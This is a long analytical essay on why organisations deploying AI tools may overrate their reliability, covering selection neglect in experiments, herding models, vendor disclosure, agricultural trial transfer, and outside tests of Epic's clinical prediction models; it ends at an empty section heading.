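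Baumann and colleagues estimate that expecting one percentage point more of its domestic competitors to invest in AI led a firm to raise the planned share of its own investment going to AI by 0.57 percentage points. Expectations about foreign competitors had no statistically significant effect.

These firms had also underestimated how many domestic competitors had invested in AI, by an average of 14 points in the paper's main analysis. The gap is more than 20 points in the paper's summary and about 18 in Ferrando and colleagues. The true share ranged from 20% in Greece to 48% in Austria, but average guesses ranged only from about 12% to 22%. Firms in every country thought AI investment was more common in the three big economies than at home, although in six countries it was actually more common at home.

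### Following competitors and learning from them

Firms that misjudge their competitors this badly can't have been watching them very closely, which counts somewhat against premise 1. But they do respond when someone gives them a figure. Both Cullen's and Baumann's teams measured the response with a simple formula:

new estimate = α × figure received + (1 − α) × old estimate

The weight α is 0 if a firm ignores the new figure and 1 if it fully accepts the figure. Cullen and colleagues estimated a weight of 0.26, and Baumann and colleagues estimated 0.35 for figures about domestic firms. Suppose an insurer thinks 10% of similar insurers have invested in AI and hears that the true share is 40%. With a weight of 0.35, it would raise its estimate to 20.5%.

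Firms in these experiments received survey statistics from official institutions. They might give less weight to a vendor's claims, or more if the vendor tells a vivid story about an insurer they know. The experiments didn't compare the two sources. They also measured beliefs about how many competitors use AI, not how often it fails.

A firm can also follow competitors without learning anything from them. Baumann and colleagues describe both motives in a model that, for a single country, comes down to this:

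k = (1 − λ)E[ω] + λE[K]

Here k is how much the firm invests in AI, E[ω] is how productive it expects AI to be, and E[K] is how much it expects other firms to invest on average. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the value of investing depends on what others invest. If λ is 0, news that competitors are investing matters only because it suggests that AI is productive. If λ is close to 1, the firm invests mainly because its competitors do. An insurer might then buy an AI claims agent to avoid falling behind, even if its opinion of the agent's reliability hasn't improved.

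The experiments give only weak evidence about which motive is stronger. In the euro area, firms responded more to domestic competitors when their home market was less concentrated. This suggests they feared falling behind, since a firm with many close competitors has more to fear than one with few. In Italy, the effect on plans for robots was somewhat larger in more concentrated markets, which would fit better with learning, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

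A fair account of the agent's failures could change how the insurer decides to use it if the insurer overrates the agent's reliability and is buying it for that reason. But if the insurer is buying the agent because its competitors have one, it might fully understand the risks and still go ahead.

None of the three experiments told firms how often AI had failed or how many firms had given it up. The euro-area figures counted every company that had ever invested in AI, so an insurer that had bought a claims agent and then abandoned it would still have counted as an investor. The Italian figure included companies that were only experimenting and some that planned to adopt AI or robots by the end of the year. Farmers in Ghana could see when acquaintances dug up their pineapples, but these surveys did not separate firms that had given up AI from firms that were thriving with it.

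Ehrgott, Hottenrott and Lergetporer (2025), in *Firms’ Reactions to Information about Workers’ AI Acceptance*, registered an experiment that tells managers how willing workers in their sector are to accept AI. An insurer could use this information to predict whether its claims staff will object to an AI agent, but not how many claims the agent will get wrong.

### When good news corrects a pessimist

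Success stories may do more good than harm if firms start out underrating AI, and some firms do underrate it in at least one respect. *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) surveyed German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025, inviting everyone on the profession's official register. The advisers estimated what share of the core tasks in four tax occupations a computer could do. A randomly chosen majority then saw experts' estimates next to their own.

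The experts' figures were much higher than the advisers'. They came from a German government research institute, which lists the core tasks of each occupation and calculates the percentage that existing technology could automate. The result was 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors. Advisers who saw these figures raised their own estimates, especially for the less skilled jobs. They also became more open to adopting AI and more likely to plan training for their staff.

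If these advisers had been avoiding useful software because they thought it couldn't do the work, the information helped them. Many small companies could benefit in the same way. In the euro area survey, firms that made little or no use of AI often gave a lack of usefulness or skills as the reason. After hearing a few good customer stories, some of them might try something that would help.

But the tax advisers learned what computers can do, not how reliably they do it. The institute's percentage gives every core task equal weight and counts each one as either automatable or not. Software that can prepare a payroll might still make a mistake in one payroll out of fifty. An adviser could underestimate what software can do and overestimate how reliably it does it. Encouraging news about what is possible might then correct the first error and make the second worse.

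A firm that underestimates how many competitors use AI may still think AI is reliable. An insurer might think that few competitors have bought an AI claims agent because most are slow or short of money, yet believe that the agent hardly ever makes mistakes.

For *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) recruited about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain, more than 70% of whom already felt positive about AI. Some watched a two-minute video about research on AI's productivity benefits, others watched one about its potential to replace workers, and the rest watched one with general facts about AI companies. The productivity video had no significant average effect on managers' plans to adopt AI or their willingness to argue for it. Merritt and colleagues think this is because most managers had already heard about the benefits. The video did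 make managers with little AI experience more willing to argue for AI.

The video about job losses reduced managers' intention to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, so roughly two in three of them fell below the average for those who saw the neutral video. They also saw fewer benefits and more risks in AI. But a system that replaces a claims handler might do the job without errors, so their reaction is weak evidence of how managers would respond to learning that AI makes errors.

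Whether success-biased information makes a firm's beliefs more accurate therefore depends on what the firm believed before. Suppose the insurer's agent settles 90% of claims correctly. If the managers first expected 70%, and the vendor's case studies raised their estimate to 98%, they would be off by 8 points instead of 20. But they might then stop having staff check every payment, which they would have kept doing if they still expected 70%.

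## Whether learners allow for the failures they are not shown

According to Premise 3, deployers are optimistic because of selection neglect, the habit of treating the cases one sees as a random sample. An insurer that did not correct for selection at all would read about the vendor's three happy customers and conclude that nearly every customer is happy.

Selection neglect can look like ordinary optimism, but it has a different cause. An optimistic manager expects things to go well whatever the evidence, perhaps from overrating the firm's abilities. A manager with selection neglect may have no such leaning, but mistakenly treats the cases they see as representative. Seeing the results of all the vendor's customers would correct that mistake, whereas an optimist would stay hopeful.

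Herding can happen even among people who reason perfectly. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* sets out a simple version. Suppose insurers decide one after another whether to buy an AI agent that is as likely to be bad as good. Each runs a private trial that points to the right decision 70% of the time, and each sees what earlier insurers decided but not their trial results. If the first two buy, the third should buy even if its own trial went badly, because two purchases are better evidence than one trial. The same is true for every later insurer, so their trials no longer affect what anyone decides. If insurers toss a coin whenever the evidence is evenly balanced, they end up herding on the wrong choice about a quarter of the time. Publishing every trial result would prevent this, but publishing only the good ones would leave people with selection neglect as badly informed as ever.

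### What the missing cases do to the numbers

Let p be the true failure rate, f the chance that a failure gets published and s the chance that a success does. The share of failures among published cases is then:

q = pf / (pf + (1 − p)s)

Suppose 100 firms have deployed a claims agent and 20 of them have failed with it. If each success has a 30% chance of being published and each failure a 2% chance, the expected numbers are 24 published successes and 0.4 published failures. The share of published cases that are failures, q, is then about 1.6%. Someone who took the published cases at face value would put the failure rate at about a twelfth of its true level.

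Someone who knew that successes were 15 times as likely as failures to be published could undo the distortion by working with odds:

p / (1 − p) = (s / f) × q / (1 − q)

In the example, q / (1 − q) is 0.4 divided by 24, or 1/60. Multiplying by 15 gives 1/4, which means one failure for every four successes, or a failure rate of 20%. The calculation requires only the ratio of s to f, but the result depends heavily on it. An insurer that guessed a ratio of 5 would get a failure rate of about 8%, and one that guessed 45 would get 43%. An insurer can't tell from the vendor's case studies which guess is closer.

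Even a perfect reasoner who knew s and f would learn little about the true failure rate from 24 published successes and no failures. When q is 1.6%, a set of 24 published cases will contain 0.4 failures on average, and about two times in three it will contain none. If the true failure rate were only 5%, the set would contain no failures 92% of the time, and if it were 40%, this would still happen 35% of the time. If the 24 cases were instead chosen at random from firms with a 20% failure rate, they would contain no failures only about once in 200 times.

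The number of success stories could help the insurer a little. If it knew that 100 firms had bought the agent and that 30% of successes get published, 24 stories would suggest about 80 successes. But the insurer would have to guess the publication rate, and even if the guess were right, 65 or 95 successes could easily produce 24 stories by chance.

Deployers should therefore often remain about as uncertain after seeing a vendor's chosen cases as they were before. If they did, they would not be too optimistic, and premise 3 would be false.

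### Numbers that stay off the screen

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested whether people correct for missing information when they have everything they need to do so. At the University of Bonn, a computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate the average of the six draws. Each participant saw one of the draws and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining draws on the side the participant had guessed, adding some from the other side if there were fewer than three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before starting, and earned more for accurate estimates.

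In one task, a participant who guessed "above" would see 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so the best guess for each was 70, and including them gives the correct answer of 110. A control group of 38 people saw the same four numbers and two 70s in place of the missing ones, and their average answer was 109.8. The 74 people who had to think of the missing numbers themselves gave an average answer of 119.4, about halfway between the correct answer and the naive answer of 130. Across all eight tasks, the difference between the groups was 40% to 60% of the distance from the correct answer to the naive one.

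Few participants answered halfway, though. About half followed a reasonably stable rule, and 87% of those either reasoned correctly or ignored the missing numbers completely. If deployers divided in the same way over the 100 firms, those who reasoned correctly would put the failure rate at 20%, and those who ignored the missing failures would put it at 1.6%. The average estimate might be about 11%, but hardly any deployer would believe that figure, and the main concern would be the deployers who underestimated the rate at 1.6%.

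Most participants could do the arithmetic. When Enke asked them for the likely average of ten numbers that were all above 100, or all below it, almost 80% got it right. They seem to have gone wrong because they didn't think of the missing numbers at all. In another version, the computer showed four of eight numbers, chosen at random, so participants had no selection to correct for and only needed to remember that the other four would average about 100. Many still averaged just the four they could see.

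Harder arithmetic also made people more likely to neglect the missing numbers. Enke compared a version in which all the high numbers were 130 with one in which they were awkward figures such as 104, 114 and 148. The missing numbers were equally easy to work out in both, since they were all 70 for anyone who had guessed "above". Participants with the awkward figures still spent longer on the task and neglected the missing numbers more. A manager working out what a vendor's savings figures would mean for the insurer's own budget may be similarly unlikely to think about the customers the brochure leaves out.

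### Investing on the strength of other people's projects

A firm that copies others' successes faces a selection problem even if every result gets published, because firms don't start projects at random. In a 2018 model by the economist Philippe Jehiel, an investor forms an impression of a new project and looks up how past projects that made the same impression turned out. The record contains only projects that someone chose to back, and that person had usually seen something else to like in them. These projects were therefore better, on average, than the investor's impression alone would suggest.

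In *Everyday econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023) turned the model into a game with three ten-sided dice. A project succeeds if the dice add up to at least 22, and each investor sees only one die. In the later rounds, investing costs €1 and a success pays €3.40. An investor who sees a 6 has a 15% chance of success, so investing returns an average of 51 cents for each €1 spent, and the investor should decline.

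Suppose the other investors, who each see a different die, back every project that shows them a 6 or more. Of the projects they have backed that would also show this investor a 6, 30% succeed. At that rate a project is worth €1.02, so an investor who sees a 6 and trusts the record backs the project. If everyone reasons this way, the record still looks just good enough to justify these investments. Investors then back half of all projects, although only those showing a 9 or 10 are worth the money.

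Barron and colleagues had 192 people play 20 rounds of this game in a Berlin laboratory. They explained how the dice determined success and gave each player a growing database of other players' results. Over the last five rounds, players who could see how every project turned out, including those nobody had backed, invested 28% of the time. Players who saw only the projects that others had backed invested 36% of the time. This gap of eight percentage points suggests selection neglect. Even players with complete information invested more often than the 20% expected of someone who worked out the odds correctly and cared only about the expected payoff. In a further version, players who didn't know how the dice determined success invested even more often. An insurer is more like these players, because it has no formula for when a claims agent will work.

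The model also predicts that learning from better-informed people makes the mistake worse. To test this, Barron and colleagues replaced one player in each group of three with a computer that saw all three dice and invested only in winning projects. The human players invested 42% of the time. But when all the players in a group saw the same die, they invested 29% of the time, about as often as players with complete information. Each player had the same information the others had used to choose their projects, so the record was a fair guide to any project worth considering.

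A competitor that judges well which claims suit an agent, and gives it only those, will get excellent results. The better the competitor's judgement, the more those results will mislead an insurer that plans to give the agent every claim. If the competitor also publishes its results only when they are good, the insurer has to allow for selection in both the claims and the published results.

A second experiment, run online, looked at individuals. Participants made investment choices in the dice game and then chose among lotteries with stated odds. One set of lotteries had the true odds from the dice game, and another had the odds that a naive reader of the record would infer. The researchers compared each person's choices to tell which odds that person seemed to have in mind, regardless of their taste for risk. Of 202 people in the main version, 47% invested in the dice game exactly as they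 did with the naive odds, 25% invested even more, 8% were between naive and correct, and only 3% matched the correct odds exactly.

Those figures probably overstate selection neglect, because people who had no record to look at also invested too much. Some of them may have found the dice confusing. To check, Barron and colleagues lowered the winning total from 22 to 17, which brought people without a record closer to the correct choices. Among 100 people who had a record, 79% still showed at least some neglect.

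Missing results can also make people too pessimistic. Kevin He (2018), in *Mislearning from Censored Data*, models managers who interview candidates one at a time and stop when they find a good one. Their records therefore contain runs of bad candidates but no runs of good ones. If the managers also expect good luck to follow bad (the gambler's fallacy), they read too much into the bad runs and become too pessimistic about the people they could hire. Insurers that tried one vendor after another until something worked might make the same mistake about vendors. Premise 3 requires the missing cases to be mostly failures, which is true of the cases vendors don't show their customers.

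### What survivors seem to teach

People who see only successes can also draw the wrong lessons about how to succeed. Jerker Denrell, who studies how organisations learn, argues that high and sustained performance can be a sign of risky and inefficient practices.

Suppose 100 insurers have staff check their AI agent's payments, and each saves £1 million a year. Another 100 drop the checks. Half of these save £3 million each, while the other half lose £1 million each on bad payments and abandon the agent. Both groups save £1 million on average. But a consultant who visited only the insurers still using the agent would find that those without checks were saving three times as much as those with them. The consultant would find the same if the insurers that abandoned the agent had lost £5 million each, even though dropping the checks would then have led to an average loss of £1 million.

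Denrell once asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had studied failures as well as successes. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004), they replied, "we haven't looked at failures, but that's because we're interested in success".

A large randomised experiment suggests that knowing success stories are selective is not enough to make people allow for the missing failures. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed some participants successful companies whose founders had all graduated from college, and showed others successful companies whose founders had all dropped out. Participants then bet on a new company, with money at stake. Of those who had seen graduates, 87% bet on graduates, compared with 32% of those who had seen dropouts, according to One Useful Thing's *When Survivorship Bias meets Superstitious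 Learning*.

Participants acknowledged that the examples were biased but did not fully allow for it. If they had, the two groups would have bet similarly, since neither set of examples showed how often graduates or dropouts fail. A manager who recognizes that a vendor has picked its best customers as examples may therefore still be too impressed by them.

### If buyers took silence as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out a respectable argument that vendors shouldn't be able to hide their failures for long. Suppose five vendors sell claims agents with reliabilities of 99%, 95%, 90%, 80% and 60%, and each can prove its figure. If buyers assume that a silent vendor is average, at about 85%, the best three vendors will do better by publishing. Buyers then know that a silent vendor must be one of the remaining two, which average 70%, so the vendor at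 80% publishes as well. Only the vendor at 60% is still silent, so buyers can work out that it is the least reliable without seeing a single failure.

The argument holds only if every vendor knows its own figure and can prove it cheaply. Many vendors may never have measured it well enough to satisfy a careful buyer. Publishing a figure can also bring legal trouble, as it did for Pieces Technologies in Texas. A vendor hiding a bad figure can therefore look the same to buyers as one that has never measured its failures or that stays silent to avoid legal risk.

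Buyers also have to be suspicious enough of what they are not told. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a game where one player could disclose or withhold private information and another had to respond. Players with good news disclosed it, and those with bad news tended to withhold it. Many of the responders were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on how they had done. The players who kept quiet expected to gain by it and often did, as they were largely right about how the others would react.

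This weakens the idea that markets will force vendors to disclose, though the effect of feedback leaves some hope. It's hard to say how much feedback buyers would need. Enke gave one group six practice tasks, and after every two told them the correct answers and what they would have earned. They neglected the missing numbers as much as ever. An insurer might choose a claims agent once every few years and take months to learn whether it chose well. It would get far less feedback than a participant in an experiment, and the feedback would be harder to interpret, because an agent's poor performance could be due to the vendor, the insurer's own instructions or an unusual run of claims.

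### One success heard four times

Even the successes a deployer hears about may be fewer than they seem. The same satisfied insurer might appear on the vendor's website, in a trade magazine, in a consultant's slides and on a conference stage. A manager who saw all four could easily remember them as four different insurers, especially if the consultant had left out the name.

Suppose managers initially think an agent is equally likely to be good or bad, and they would be twice as likely to hear a given success story if it were good. One story should raise their estimate that it is good from 50% to 67%. Four independent stories would each double the odds, bringing them to 16 to 1 and raising the estimate to 94%. If all four are retellings of the same story, the estimate should still be about 67%.

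Barron and colleagues cite experiments by Enke and Florian Zimmermann in which people counted the same information twice when it reached them in overlapping signals. Double counting is a separate error from selection neglect. A manager could allow carefully for unpublished failures and still count one success four times. A manager who makes both errors overlooks the failures and also counts some successes more than once. Asking which company is behind each story would prevent much of the double counting but would not reveal the failures.

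### Professional buyers and reminders

Most participants in these experiments played unfamiliar games for small sums. Firms that buy AI have more at stake, more time and often staff whose job is to check vendors' claims. They can ask for the names of former customers or insist on a trial.

The best evidence on professionals comes from finance. An investment company that runs many funds can advertise whichever have done well lately, much as an AI vendor can choose which customers to mention. Koehler and Mercer (2009), in *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements*, found that the median advertised fund ranked at the 79th percentile for performance or higher. In their experiment, financial professionals and novices both took the advertised results at face value unless the advertisement made it plain that the company had selected them. Since people who work in finance overlooked the unadvertised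 funds, a claims director can hardly be expected to think of the customers a vendor leaves out. But judging an advertisement in an experiment is a much smaller decision than signing a contract negotiated over several months, and none of these experiments involved firms that were buying AI.

Ability and effort helped a little in Enke's tasks. People with better school grades neglected the missing numbers less, and so did people who took longer. But the effect of time was small. If it was causal, a person who ignored the missing numbers would have needed about four more minutes per task to start answering correctly. The average answer took 48 seconds. Consulting colleagues may not help much either. In an earlier set of experiments, Enke showed participants the estimates of two others who had received the same selected information, then let them revise their own. Most didn't.

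It helped to remind people of the information they hadn't seen. Enke added a line to the instructions and the screen telling 72 participants to pay attention to the numbers the computer hadn't shown them. On a scale where 0 is a correct answer and 1 is a completely naive one, average neglect fell from 0.5 to 0.3 and the median fell from 0.5 to 0.1. Koehler and Mercer found that a simple cue about the wider set of funds could remove the error for advertisements from a large, well-known company.

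Barron and colleagues tried two ways to make people less naive, and neither worked. Before the dice game, they asked some participants leading questions designed to make them notice the problem. They gave others a table showing how many projects earlier investors had chosen to back. Reducing the number of dice from three to two did help. On a scale where 0 is completely naive and 1 is correct, the average score rose from −0.09 to 0.27, still far from correct.

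The difference probably lies in what people could do once they remembered the missing cases. Enke's participants knew straight away that a missing number was likely to be about 70. In the dice game, people who remembered the unbacked projects still had the difficult task of working out how those projects would have changed the odds. The insurer's managers face an even harder problem, because they may remember that some customers must have given up on the agent but have no similar figure to fill in for them. A warning at the foot of a case study that "results may vary" would be unlikely to give them one. The vendor could help much more by stating how many customers had bought the agent and how many had stopped using it.

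## Whether a result at one site holds at another

If the vendor published the results of every insurer that had bought its claims agent, including those that stopped using it, selection neglect would no longer matter because no cases would be missing. The insurer would still have to decide how far the results applied to its own claims.

An agent that did well at other insurers may do worse at a new one for three reasons. The vendor may have started with insurers where the agent was likely to do well, such as those with tidy records and simple policies. Staff may have taken unusual care while the vendor's engineers were in the office, for instance by chasing missing documents before the agent saw a claim. The other insurers may also have had different customers, policies and weather. A single success rate can reflect all three. Agricultural researchers have partly separated such effects using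 a set of fertiliser trials in Kenya.

### Trial plots and ordinary fields

In 2014 and 2015 the research centre IITA tested fertiliser packages for maize and soybean with 336 farmers in 48 villages of western Kenya. Each farmer grew the crop with the package on some plots and without it on others. *Reconciling yield gains in agronomic trials with returns under African smallholder conditions* (Laajaj, Macours and colleagues, 2020) used these trials to estimate how much of the yield gain would remain on ordinary farms.

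An agronomist led the planting, fertilising and harvesting. The farmers did the weeding, and a village contact checked every week that they had done it. Villagers nominated about half of the farmers as good growers who would be interested, which is a common way to recruit for a trial, and the researchers picked the other half at random. The researchers also recorded how the farmers managed nearby plots outside the trial.

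They could not simply ask more farmers to use the package under normal conditions, because those farmers would have known that their plots were part of a study. Instead, they used the trial data to estimate how the gain from the package depended on the way farmers managed the plot, on the soil and on the farmers themselves. In simplified form:

gain = a + b × management + c × soil + d × farmer's characteristics

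They then replaced the trial values with values for representative farmers' ordinary plots and recalculated the gain. The table shows the value of the extra crop divided by the cost of the package, so a figure below 1 means a loss.

| | Maize | Soybean |
|---|---|---|
| Usual trial calculation | 3.9 | 12.5 |
| Counting missing plants and failed plots | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| Also assuming ordinary management, soil and farmers | 4.2 | 0.6 |

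The first correction is to include the losses from dead plants and failed plots. Agronomists who want to know a crop's potential often scale up the harvest to make up for dead plants and leave out plots that failed completely, but a farmer pays for fertiliser on the whole plot. A third of the soybean plants were missing, and including the losses halved the gain from the soybean package. Including them also lowered measured maize yields by 30%, but it hardly changed the gain from the maize package, because plots with the package kept 91% of their plants and plots without it kept only 79%. The fertiliser may have helped maize survive by suppressing Striga, a parasitic weed, and the usual calculation leaves out that benefit.

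Correcting for management lowered the gain for both crops. Farmers looked after their trial plots better than their other plots on every measure the researchers used. Nominated and randomly chosen farmers managed their land about equally well, so the extra care seems to have come from being in a trial rather than from being a good farmer.

The plots that farmers offered for the trials were more likely than their other land to be poor or to have Striga, though also closer to home and more likely to have been fertilised the season before. The maize package seems to work less well on such plots, so correcting for soil raised the expected gain for maize. It lowered the gain for soybean, which after all the corrections was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Differences in farmers' wealth and skill had no sizeable further effect.

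Laajaj and colleagues estimate that the soybean package would have paid for itself on 47% of farms and the maize package on about 85%, even though the usual calculation made the soybean package look about three times as good a buy. Both percentages leave out the cost of extra labour, so the true ones are probably lower.

Agronomists know that technologies do better in trials than on farms, and often assume that farmers will get 5% to 30% less than the potential yield. A discount of that size would have been far too small for soybean and unnecessary for maize. An insurer that always halved a vendor's claimed savings would likewise still buy some AI agents that lost money, and would turn down others that would have saved as much as the vendor claimed.

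The trials ran for three seasons, and most farmers missed at least one. Those who took part in all three had larger gains from the packages. An analyst who looked only at these farmers would have overstated the gain by 28% for maize and 64% for soybean. A vendor makes the same mistake if it reports the average savings of only those customers who have used its agent for three years.

The corrections are estimates, and the factors that Laajaj and colleagues measured explain only about a fifth to a quarter of the variation in gains. The figure of 0.6 could also be too pessimistic in the long run, because farmers who took up soybean for good might learn to manage it better or move it to land that suited it. An insurer's staff might likewise learn over time which claims to give the agent.

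### When more neighbours don't help

Farmers in a uniform area can learn a lot from one another's harvests. Munshi (2004), in *Social learning in a heterogeneous population*, compared wheat and rice growers in India during the Green Revolution. Growing conditions varied more in the rice regions, and the new rice varieties were sensitive to features of a farm that a neighbour could not easily observe. Wheat growers responded strongly to their neighbours' experience with the new seed. Rice growers did not, and seem to have compensated by experimenting more on their own land.

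If a neighbour's rice did well because the field was lower and wetter, a farmer can allow for that difference only if they can observe it. Otherwise, the farmer can't tell whether the good harvest came from the seed or the field. Similarly, an insurer may know that a competitor sells the same kind of policy, but not that the competitor's customers mostly submit claims through an app that rejects blurred photographs.

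Hearing from more sites helps less than one might expect. Suppose the true reliability of a claims agent varies between insurers with a standard deviation of σ, and an insurer uses the average result of n others to predict its own. If nothing else is known about the differences between them, the typical size of its error is:

σ × √(1 + 1/n)

With a σ of 5 percentage points, the typical error is about 7 points after hearing from one insurer, 5.6 after hearing from four and 5 after hearing from a hundred. Other insurers' results can show how well the agent does on average, but not how far this insurer is from that average. If the agent is about 90% reliable, a test on 500 of the insurer's own claims, chosen at random, would have a typical error of 1.3 points. This supports the approach of Munshi's rice growers, who tried the seed themselves.

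The sites that already use a technology also differ from those that don't. In *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption*, Suri (2011) asked why so few farmers plant hybrid maize when it raises average profits so much. She attributes this to benefits and costs that both vary from farm to farm. In her estimates for Kenya, the farmers who would have gained most from hybrid seed, before the cost of getting it, did not use it. They lived where roads and other infrastructure were poor, so the seed was expensive to obtain. Another group had lower returns but did use it. A third group gained nothing from hybrid seed and switched in and out of using it.

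Existing users' results can therefore understate what a technology would do elsewhere. An insurer with old computer systems might gain more from a claims agent than any current customer does, but have to pay much more to connect it. Suri's third group also suggests that users don't always abandon a technology because it failed. Some of the insurers that dropped the agent may have found that it worked but made no difference to their profits.

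Differences between sites make results from elsewhere a less precise guide, but they don't by themselves make those results too optimistic. That happens only if the published sites are better than the rest (premise 2) or their staff are more careful. The first half of premise 4 is well supported if it means only that results from elsewhere are a weak check on a belief that is already too optimistic.

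### The sepsis model

Epic Systems supplies patient-record software to a large share of American hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, so that hospitals can alert staff when the risk is high. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before anyone had evaluated it independently.

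Epic reported that its sepsis model had an AUROC of between 0.76 and 0.83 at three sites. AUROC is the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In 2021, researchers published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false alarms.

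*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collects outside tests of this and other Epic models. The table compares the AUROC that Epic reported with the results of those tests.

| Epic model | Epic's figure | Average of outside tests | Lowest and highest outside results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
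| Patient deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

Epic's figure for the deterioration model almost exactly matched the average result. But results ranged from 0.63 among 500 COVID-19 patients to 0.85 at one hospital in Connecticut, so a hospital that relied on Epic's figure could still have found that the model performed much worse there. Some of the weaker results in the table come from groups of patients for whom a general model might be expected to perform poorly. For example, the 0.51 for readmission comes from 467 outpatients on long courses of antibiotics.

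The sepsis model had other problems besides the change of hospital. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that its use of antibiotics as a predictor may have contributed to the gap in results. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model can score well by predicting what the doctor already suspects. They also point to Epic's definition of sepsis, which did not follow clinical criteria, so part of the gap came from the way of counting, as it did with the dead soybean plants.

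In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses a different kind of algorithm and which each hospital can adjust using records of its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, which this time supported the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported from its own tests. The new version also performed better than the old one at all four health systems.

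In the same study, the old version's AUROC was 0.84 at one of the health systems, slightly better than Epic had claimed, and 0.65 at another. An honest recommendation from doctors at the first could therefore have misled doctors at the second.

Even a good AUROC doesn't tell a hospital where to set the alert. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the new version, the University of Michigan would have needed to alert staff at a score of 14 out of 100, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more cases. The share of alerts that are right also depends on how common sepsis is:

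share of alerts that are right = s × p / (s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p))

The share of a sepsis model's alerts that are correct depends partly on how common sepsis is at the site. Suppose a model catches 60% of sepsis cases and correctly raises no alert for 90% of other patients. If 7% of patients get sepsis, about 31% of its alerts will be correct. If 2% do, only 11% will be, even though the model is no worse at telling patients apart. Sepsis rates at the four health systems ranged from 2.2% to 7.1%, and between 13% and 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis.

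The better results leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, because Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from that hour if a blood count isn't back yet. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory, and a hospital still has to find and treat them. The alerts themselves may have made the model look more accurate, because a doctor who sees one may order tests and antibiotics, which form part of the study's definition of sepsis. Sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small.

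### How many hospitals test on their own patients

Hospitals have had reason to be more cautious since 2021, and many now do some of their own testing. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) analysed a 2024 survey answered by about half of US general hospitals. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 65.6% had checked most or all of them for accuracy on their own patients' data, a larger share than the year before. Among the same hospitals, 46.7% had checked most or all of their models for both accuracy and bias and also monitored them after launch, while 32.6% did none of these things for most of their models.

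Hospitals reported on their own checks, and the survey did not ask how thorough those checks were. Other evidence suggests that they vary a lot. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* interviewed 25 health-system executives in 2026, and 92% said their organisations evaluated other companies' AI tools before using them. Only 11 of the 25 had a data platform or other environment in which to test the tools. Some found it hard to test AI built into a vendor's software, such as Epic's models. The Center for Connected Medicine, which helped run this survey, is part of UPMC, a Pittsburgh health system. UPMC has built its own platform for testing AI (UPMC Enterprises, 2026), so it has some interest in showing that others lack one.

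Meanwhile, the number of models to test has grown. In the 2025 survey, 77% of hospitals used generative AI, more than double the share a year earlier (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). About 70% used AI to predict risks to inpatients, as the sepsis model does.

Generative AI adds another difference between sites, because each site writes its own instructions for the model. *Hidden failure modes of large language models in healthcare-associated infection surveillance* (2026) tested an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1 Thinking, on 70 written cases of possible hospital infections. The model was 78.6% accurate with one set of instructions and 95.7% accurate with another that kept it closely to the official rules. Two hospitals could therefore use the same model on the same cases and correctly report error rates of about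 21% and 4%.

### Emergency texts in 55 languages

A deployer may have no result from another site. For *LLMs in the Real World*, Court, Downing and Elsner (2026) visited the emergency call centre of an Ohio city of 900,000 people, which had begun to offer machine translation for text messages to 911. The promotional material said residents could now text in their native language. The software company had given the staff who ran the service no evaluation data, and no human translator checked the translations at the time or afterwards.

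Two of the visitors' colleagues, who spoke Arabic and Nepali, tried the system and quickly had problems. It was meant to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, but people usually text in dialect. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most local Nepali speakers belong to a Bhutanese-Nepali community that texts almost entirely in Latin letters. The colleague who tested it in Nepali wasn't sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard.

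The system might translate formal Nepali perfectly well, and so could score very well on a test of standard Nepali sentences. That test could still be useless to this call centre, because the people it serves don't write that way. In one afternoon, two people who knew the community helped find a problem that a much larger test elsewhere could have missed.

This is a single case, and the service was too new for Court and colleagues to measure how often it failed or whether anyone came to harm. It was also an extra option, since the centre prefers voice calls and provides human interpreters for them. But a texter would have had little chance to notice a bad translation, because the system didn't tell senders that a machine was translating. It showed both versions of a message to the dispatcher, who usually couldn't read the original.

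### What one right answer suggests about the next

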